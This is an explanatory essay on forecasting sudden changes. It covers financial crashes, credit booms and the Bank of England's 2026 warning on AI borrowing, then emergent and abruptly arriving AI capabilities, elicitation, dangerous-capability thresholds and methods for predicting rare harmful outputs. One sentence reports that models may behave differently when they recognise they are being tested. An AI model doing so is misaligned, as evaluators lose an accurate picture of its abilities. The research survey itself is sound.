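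Variance generally rose before the crashes, as it does when noise grows stronger, but autocorrelation did not rise consistently. Guttal and colleagues therefore concluded that the crashes were probably noise-induced and that rising variance might still serve as a warning.

They then searched 115 years of the Dow for similar rises, a step most studies of past crashes skip, and found 16. Five came before the four major crashes, four before smaller crises, and seven before nothing notable. On this count, nine of the 16 signals were correct, and every major crash had at least one.

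The count of correct signals depends on generous definitions. One signal came three years before the 1929 crash, another began more than four years before the crash of 2000, and one of the smaller crises counted was in Israel. If a crisis had to begin within a year of the start of a signal, only seven of the 16 signals would be correct, even including the one for the Israeli crisis. Researchers who study the log-periodic model also count a Dow crash in 1962, when there was no signal. The nearest signal had ended in April 1961 and is one of the seven false alarms. Signals were present for about 22 of the 115 years.

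In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) used shorter records of 200 and 500 trading days before four crises. For 2008, they also studied the TED spread, a measure of credit risk based on the gap between two interest rates, and the VIX, a measure of expected volatility. They compared each trend with trends in 1,000 artificial price series. The table gives the probability of getting a rise at least as strong by chance.

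| Crisis and record | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.045 | 0.309 | 0.838 | 0.439 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | 0.668 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | 0.900 | 0.062 | 0.825 | 0.683 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.833 | 0.052 |
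| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.193 | 0.974 | 0.702 | 0.331 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | 0.872 | 0.971 | 0.825 | 0.710 |

Only the rise in autocorrelation before Black Monday is significant at the 5% level, and it disappears in the longer record. We would expect about one such result from 24 tests even if no market ever slowed down. A third indicator, mutual information, also gave a significant result for the TED spread, but Diks and colleagues traced it to a brief period of unusually large fluctuations, and it vanished when they corrected for this.

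The two studies agree that markets do not reliably slow down before crashes, but they disagree on whether variance reliably rises. Diks and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of crises, record lengths and statistical tests. They add that slowing may be hard to find in share prices because these behave much like a random walk, in which each change starts from the latest price and nothing pulls the price back to a fixed level. The market then has no stable state to lose, and autocorrelation is close to 1 even in calm times.

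### What follows a steep price rise

The economist Eugene Fama has argued that bubbles are recognisable only in hindsight, because people remember the booms that burst and forget the ones that did not. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this on US industries from 1926 to 2014 by starting from large price rises, instead of from crashes, and looking at what usually followed. It found 40 cases in which an industry's share prices at least doubled within two years and rose far more than the market.

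After 21 of the 40 steep rises (about 52%), prices fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years. The probability of such a fall in a randomly chosen two-year period was only 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles* (2017). But an alarm after every steep rise would still have been wrong almost half the time. Forty cases are also a small sample, especially as several industries often boom together.

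Fama was right about average returns. After a steep rise, the industries did about as well as the rest of the market, because some kept going up. For example, health-sector shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and did not fall much until 1981. An investor who sold after every steep rise would have avoided the crashes but missed gains of about the same value.

Greenwood and colleagues could partly distinguish the booms that crashed from those that continued by looking at volatility, trading volume, how many new shares companies issued and the shape of the price rise. None of these features gives the date of a crash, but a cautious investor can use them to decide how much of an industry's shares to hold.

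### Credit booms and banking crises

Research on banking crises concentrates on debt because a fall in share prices does the most damage when banks and their borrowers cannot absorb the losses. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They looked for periods when credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of their data and asset-price growth was in the top third, analysing businesses and households separately. They used share prices for businesses and house prices for households.

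After credit and asset prices had both grown unusually fast, the probability of a financial crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither had. Neither indicator was as informative alone. A plausible reason is that when prices fall after a credit boom, many borrowers owe more than their assets are worth, and their lenders suffer losses at the same time.

Under the cost-loss rule, such an alarm justifies precautions that cost less than 40% of the loss they prevent. For instance, a central bank could require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which helps no matter when the crisis comes.

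Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-country causes and consequences of the 2008 crisis*, tried to explain why the crisis hit some countries much harder than others. They compared 107 countries on dozens of possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier, including house prices, share prices, bank regulation, trade imbalances and currency reserves. They could not link most of the commonly cited causes to the severity of the crisis. Their task was easier than prediction, because they already knew when the crisis had happened and could choose their indicators afterwards.

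These findings are compatible. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues studied when crises tend to occur, using many crises over more than 60 years, while Rose and Spiegel studied where the 2008 crisis was worst. A country without a credit boom could still suffer in 2008 if its banks owned American mortgage debt or its factories depended on American customers. Rose and Spiegel left such links between countries out of this analysis. Domestic indicators may therefore be better at showing where a crisis could start than where it will spread. According to Diks and colleagues, the statistical warning models in use before 2008 also gave little warning of that crisis.

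### How a warning can change the outcome

Unlike geological faults, investors can react to forecasts. The investor George Soros popularised the term "reflexivity" for this feedback between people's beliefs about a market and the market itself. Diks and colleagues describe market participants as "atoms that can think", whose response to a warning might trigger or accelerate a crisis.

Suppose a share costs 100 and investors see a 14% chance that it will fall to 60. They then read a warning they find convincing and raise this probability to 52%. The expected loss grows by 38% of 40, or about 15, so the warning alone lowers the share price to about 85.

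If many owners bought their shares with borrowed money, a drop of 15 may force some of them to sell to repay their lenders. Their sales push the price down further and force others to sell, so the warning makes the crash happen sooner. It could even cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Bank runs work similarly, since a sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will.

The same warning may instead prevent a crash. If it comes early, lenders can demand larger deposits, companies can borrow less, and regulators can make banks hold more capital. The price may then fall gradually or stop rising, without the forced sales that turn a decline into a collapse.

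A warning can also destroy the pattern it is based on. If traders believe that a log-periodic curve will end on 1 June, they will want to sell in May, and anyone who expects those sales will want to sell in April. Buyers disappear well before June, and the price never completes the final acceleration that the method relies on. An indicator that worked on decades of past data may therefore stop working once enough people trade on it.

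This makes public warnings hard to score. A baseless warning can look correct because it frightened investors, and a good one can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. The size of the fall also depends on the starting price. If the share in the example later falls from 85 to 60, it has lost 40% since the day before the warning, which meets the 40% standard for a crash, but only 29% since investors reacted, which does not.

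Forecasters can also use reflexivity to excuse a failed forecast. A forecaster who claims to have prevented a crash should be able to show that prices, borrowing or regulation changed after the warning, and that the people responsible for the change had taken notice of it.

A sealed forecast cannot change the market, because nobody can react to it. Sornette and colleagues withheld theirs partly to avoid encouraging speculation. But a secret forecast cannot protect anyone, and a method that works in secret may not work as well once its forecasts are public. To test the effect of publication, researchers could in principle seal all their forecasts, publish a randomly chosen half, and compare the outcomes of the two halves. This might work for individual shares, but is unlikely to work for a whole banking system.

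### The Bank of England's warning on AI borrowing

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November is a public warning whose outcome is still unknown. AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and the Bank described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy that maker's chips. The Bank is concerned that such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others, and make several weaknesses more likely to cause damage at once.

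The Bank of England expects the large technology companies that run the biggest data centres to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also estimated these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, guarantees, backup loans and promised purchases as well as existing debt, so it is not a forecast of losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

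Other institutions share some of these concerns. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, warns that current share prices depend on very ambitious expectations for AI companies' earnings, and that circular financing makes the real demand for their products hard to judge.

The Bank warned of raised risk but gave no date or probability for a crash. It had already added AI to its list of concerns in July, as The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) reported. If it repeats the warning every six months, one of its reports will eventually come shortly before a fall in the market. An average US industry has a 14% chance of a 40% fall in any two-year period, so a warning of such a fall, repeated for ten years, would have roughly an even chance of coming true by luck.

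A fair test of the warning would need an event and a deadline, such as a 40% fall in AI-related shares by November 2028. But this would test only part of the warning, which is mainly about losses spreading. The warning would be wrong about the main danger if AI shares crashed and banks and bond markets were barely affected, but right if even a modest fall in AI shares caused trouble for lenders around the world.

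The Bank's warning is harder to judge because its report also sets out what it is doing to reduce the risks. If lenders become more careful and no crisis follows, the warning may have worked, or there may have been little danger to begin with. Records of how lending and borrowing changed after November 2026 would help distinguish these explanations, but a single case is unlikely to be conclusive.

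## Have AI capabilities jumped without warning?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger AI models have it and smaller ones do not. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions improve steadily as developers enlarge the network and train it for longer, but particular skills can appear to improve much less steadily. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at several smaller sizes, then clearly better at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

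Emergent abilities are not critical transitions in the sense used in earlier sections. The small and large versions of GPT-3 are separate networks, so there is no single system whose recovery from a disturbance could slow down. A warning would have to come from an earlier trend in the ability itself or in something else researchers can measure.

### Scores that hide steady progress

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model has to get every step right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each step is p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

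| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Scores would rise slowly, from 16 to 19.8 correct steps, on a test that gives partial credit, but would jump from almost nothing to 82% on a test that counts only complete solutions. A small test exaggerates the jump. With 100 tasks, the model in the first row has a 31% chance of completing none, and would then seem to lack the ability.

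When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

However, users usually need a model to complete the whole task, and a single false step makes a proof invalid. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, even though the underlying skill grew steadily. A forecaster could in principle predict the jump, but would need to know both the number of steps in the task and the model's accuracy on each. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks.

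Some developers describe recent progress as a jump. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January that two models released in November 2025 were only incrementally better, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable (Willison, 2026). Yann Dubois, who works on training at OpenAI, links the feeling of sudden progress to falling error rates on individual steps (interview in The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

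### Thresholds in training loss

Other jumps survive a change of scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by comparing models according to their pretraining loss instead of their size. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text. The loss is the average of

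−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

On exam questions and school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used smoother scores, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

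Such a threshold helps a forecaster only after some model has crossed it. Before that, every score is at chance level, and nobody can tell whether the threshold is 2.2 or 1.5. The threshold also depends on the text used for training and measurement. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds well to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, and a careful choice of score removes some but not all of the irregularity in task performance.

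### Hidden progress during training

A single network can also learn suddenly. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one case, the network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen. It had first memorised the answers and much later learned a general method. Researchers call this delayed, sudden generalisation grokking.

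Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small network that had learned to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it turns each number into an angle and combines the angles using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number learned during training. For each possible answer c, the network in effect calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, some wrong answers also score close to 1. The network used five values of k, and only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

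Once they knew this, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how much the network relied on those five values by removing them from its output and checking how much worse it did on the training examples. The drop in performance began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but performance on new examples stayed poor until about 9,400. In between, the network gradually built the general method while still relying on memorised answers. A penalty on large parameters then eliminated the memorised answers, and performance on new examples improved abruptly.

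As with the juvenile prey in the silent catastrophe, the signal appeared only in a quantity that few people would have thought to record. Nanda and colleagues could choose the right quantity because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. Someone watching a large model acquire an unfamiliar skill would not know what to measure.

### Luck and unreliable trends

A number called the random seed determines the random values a network starts with and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their seed, on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training examples. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one.

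A researcher who trains one model of each size can therefore see a smooth curve or a jump, depending on the seeds. The study measured this with two scores, which come from BIG-Bench according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). "Linearity" measures steady improvement with size, and "breakthroughness" measures sudden improvement. Seeds that scored highly on either were easy to find.

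Suppose every run scores either 5% or 95%, and the share scoring 95% grows from 10% for small models to 90% for large ones. The average score then rises smoothly from 14% to 86%, although no individual model scores 50%. Researchers who trained many models of each size could forecast the probability that the next one would have the skill, but not whether it would. Forecasts of noise-induced tipping have the same limit, since a forecaster may know the risk of an escape without knowing when it will happen. The largest models are too expensive to train dozens of times, so researchers can estimate this probability mainly for small ones.

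Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on whether the losses of small models predict the task scores of larger ones. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The other 61% were not all jumps. *Small-Scale Experiments* mentions tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which scores fall before they recover. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries a neural network in place of the usual formulas, but still describes reliable prediction of task performance as an open challenge.

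### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

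METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. In the fit, reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, until about the end of 2029. The estimated speedup depends on how one fits the trend, and METR puts it between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

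The break may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If gw is right, the flat trend before 2026 was misleading because it reflected one company's difficulties, not the limits of the technology.

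Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up its own development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. This acceleration could continue, whereas a backlog of research will eventually run out. We cannot tell which is happening from a few models released within a year.

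The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that this curve also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly.

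If models had suddenly become much more capable in early 2026, broad measures of ability should also have departed from their earlier trends. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, nor METR's own index did. In 2024, by contrast, the highest scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

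Loss therefore missed the acceleration of 2024, and the indices have so far missed that of 2026. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, a skill that can raise test scores with little change in loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates such effects for models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall.

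Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration of 2024 in only three of four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 acceleration largely to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025, perhaps because the company began large-scale reinforcement learning later. Such a jump may not show up in an industry-wide trend until the company behind it takes the lead.

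### Proofs of famous open problems

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day.

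Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Over the next 26 years, mathematicians solved one of the seven. If solutions came at random at that rate, the chance of two or more in a given year would be about 1 in 1,400. One solution is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even at five times that rate the chance would be under 2%.

*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey from August 2026, is the best record of what was visible beforehand. It looked for changes in slope across many kinds of discovery.

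| Record | Earlier pace | 2026, up to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 2 solved and half of a third |
| Millennium Prize Problems | 1 solved since 2000 | None |
| Best exponent for matrix multiplication | Down 0.0024 since 2010 | No change |

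Records of small, frequent events already showed an acceleration, though a count of papers measures activity more than discovery. The survey called the Millennium problems "too sparse" to show a trend. The more frequent events gave observers reason to think that AI was changing mathematics, but no way to tell that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was three months away.

A forecast can depend heavily on the past period it extrapolates from, as it does for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω operations, and the August survey found no sign of faster progress on the exponent ω, whose lowest proved value was 2.3713. Lowering that value by another 0.1 would take about 600 years at the average pace since 2010, but about five years at the pace from 1969 to 1990, when it fell from 2.81 to 2.38.

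An open problem is also an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because the public record shows nothing until someone has a complete proof. If models steadily became able to solve harder problems, they could therefore produce no famous results for years and then several within months. METR reports steady progress of a related kind. It rates tasks by how long they take people, and the length of the tasks that the best models can complete had been doubling about every four months. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

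Doubling every four months multiplies the length by 64 in two years. But a forecaster could not have used this trend to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, because nobody knew how many hours of work the proof would take. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than a century and a half without success.

Published forecasts were no more specific. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* describes his prediction that AI would plausibly surpass humans at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s. About a year later, he decided that this was too slow, if anything. The August survey quotes a much bolder forecast from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected AI to settle almost all current open questions by the end of 2026. With forecasts this far apart, one was likely to look good whatever happened.

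OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster about seven months before the Navier-Stokes result, but this is doubtful as a warning. OpenAI published the figures only on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, and Pachocki linked loss values to abilities after seeing what the models could do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The clearest break is also in OpenAI's data, while the Riemann proof came from Anthropic.

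## Which AI capability jumps could arrive with no earlier trend

Detecting critical slowing down requires a stable state, fluctuations around it and frequent measurements. A series of AI models released months apart has none of these, so rising variance in their test scores would not signal a coming jump.

The ways of missing a change in lakes, faults and brains carry over to AI. AI researchers already use some of the same vocabulary. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ask whether extra training speeds up a "phase change" inside a model in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, and Howe (2026) reports precursors and false alarms in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. The closer parallels in the table are inferences from how each change escapes notice, not findings of the AI studies.

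| Route to an unexpected jump | Similar case elsewhere |
|---|---|
| New training method or architecture | A large shock from outside |
| Better prompting, tools or fine-tuning | The silent catastrophe that only a deliberate intervention could reveal |
| Last missing part of a many-step task | The predator collapse that showed only in the juvenile prey |
| Chance differences between training runs | Escape from a valley by noise |
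| Fast progress between two evaluations | The Rijke tube, where a fast rise in voltage outran the alarm |
| Tests that understate ability | A steady variable that hides a slow one |

### New methods and unlocked abilities

A trend in existing models cannot include the effect of a method nobody has yet used at scale. The best example is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when capability scores began rising faster while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed.

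But the method had a history, since Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2022 how to train a language model on its own successful reasoning. Someone who followed the research could have guessed the direction, though not the date or size of the jump. Many promising methods bring little improvement in large models. Companies usually try a new method on small models first, so their staff may get a warning that the public does not.

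An existing model can also gain abilities without being retrained from scratch. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for finding the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out what a model can do. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems, without changing the network.

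Tom Davidson and colleagues compared many such techniques in 2023 by estimating how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Trying again can help as much. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 89% of the time. The low success rate was visible beforehand, but an evaluator who recorded one attempt per problem could easily dismiss it. Once a technique is public, evaluators can apply it to every new model before release, so surprises should come mainly from techniques invented after the tests.

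### The last part of a many-step task

A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 70% of the time will complete the task about once in 1,250 attempts. An ordinary test would show no successes, but an evaluator who ran enough attempts could measure this rate and track its rise. The PassUntil method measures such low rates by sampling answers until the model succeeds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists it among the ways to forecast abilities. PassUntil's developers used it on small models to predict how often larger ones would solve a given problem.

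Repeated attempts do not help if one step of a task is impossible for the model. If a model gets 19 steps right 99% of the time but always fails the twentieth, it never completes the task. If its successor gets that step right 90% of the time and is no better at the others, the completion rate jumps from zero to 74%. Testing the steps separately would show that only one was missing, but not when a later model would be able to do it.

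OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking, called Critical, requires a many-step ability of this kind. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model met this standard. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. A model that needed guidance at even one step would not meet the standard.

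Three and a half weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities and was slowing its work on the model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). This warning came early enough to change the safeguards before release, but it was based on tests of Astra itself rather than a forecast from weaker models.

The best evidence against sudden jumps by this route is METR's finding, from years of measurements, that the length of tasks models can complete has grown steadily. But models lack different parts of what each task requires, so an average over many tasks rises smoothly even if each one goes from impossible to easy in a single step. Forecasters can therefore rely on that average to predict AI progress in general, but much less to predict when models will be able to do one dangerous task.

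### Luck in training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each size of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The ability to do this appeared at different points in different runs, and never appeared in some of the smaller models.

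Chance mattered less in larger models. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Chance may therefore matter mostly for abilities near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn, which are unfortunately the abilities that someone forecasting the next jump cares about.

### Jumps that fall between two tests

Some jumps look sudden only because the measurements were far apart. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, it grows 1.7-fold between measurements three months apart and 2.8-fold between measurements six months apart. If the doubling time fell to two months, those figures would rise to 2.8-fold and eightfold, and a safety margin that was comfortable at the slower rate would be far too small.

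Capability gains also vary in size from one release to the next, so an average rate can hide a single release that accounts for most of the improvement. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model, called Model 2, was noticeably better than its predecessor but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview, which could find severe software flaws automatically.

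Outside reviewers see the results even later. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

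A capability that jumps between releases may have risen gradually during training, and companies could detect that rise by testing unfinished versions of the model.

### Tests that understate ability

A test that has become too easy can miss further progress. The personal blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they can hardly show further improvement. It says the company still rates the risk as low, but with less confidence. In February, Anthropic had already written that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026).

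Weak elicitation has the same effect. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of safety testing in 2024, it found that some evaluations had not let the model reason step by step or choose the best of several answers, though both techniques were already well known. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

A test that understates what models can do can still show a trend. If it detects half of what every model can do, its scores rise as the models improve. Surprises come when the gap between score and ability changes, for instance when customers use better prompts than the evaluators did. Anthropic thought in 2024 that its tests were unlikely to have missed much.

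### Fine-tuning weaker models to see ahead

Several groups have tried to create a precursor where the ordinary scores show none. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning for this. They started from a simple description of an ability that appears at a threshold:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. B is roughly the score from guessing, and A measures how fast the score rises once L falls below E. While L is above E, the score stays at B, so it can't be used to estimate E.

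Fine-tuning a model on a task moves E to a higher loss, so that weaker models begin to succeed. More training examples move it further. Snell and colleagues therefore fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

They then extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

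They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in units of loss. To see how early they could have made these predictions, they refitted the curve using only the weakest versions. The table converts their results into months, assuming that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grows ninefold a year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's policy.

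| Test | Compute still needed when the prediction first worked | Warning at ninefold growth a year | Warning if progress were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times as much | 8 months | 4 months |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 5 months | 2 months |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 4 months | 2 months |

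A few months' warning would be enough to prepare extra tests or safeguards, but the method may not work as well on abilities that do not exist yet. Snell and colleagues tested it on four abilities that already existed, and they compared versions of their formula on the same four tests, so they could see which version gave the right answers. On school mathematics, one prediction also failed between two that succeeded.

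The 0.1 margin in loss is also large. In another experiment, the researchers studied Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which solved at most 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that the ability would appear after the loss fell by another 0.15, which would mean growing the model from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a factor of three in model size. Nobody can check the prediction, because Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2.

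The method may also fail where a warning is most needed. All the models were transformers, the standard design for language models, and differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Snell and colleagues caution that their curves may not apply to other designs or training methods. They also expect fine-tuning to be less effective when a task combines many skills, as an autonomous agent's work does. And because the method requires examples of the task, it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

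### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

A company may test a model on a thousand questions and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which behaviors would appear only at the larger scale. They measured the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. Even questions that a model almost always refuses usually have a small probability of producing one.

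Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. In their model, −ln(p), where p is the probability for the most dangerous question, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose −ln(p) is 10 among 100 questions and 7 among 1,000, which means probabilities of about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 1,100. It should then be 4.9 among 10,000 questions and 3.4 among 100,000, which means probabilities of about 0.7% and 3%. In practice, they fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

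The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been much further off. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they create false confidence. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical questions.

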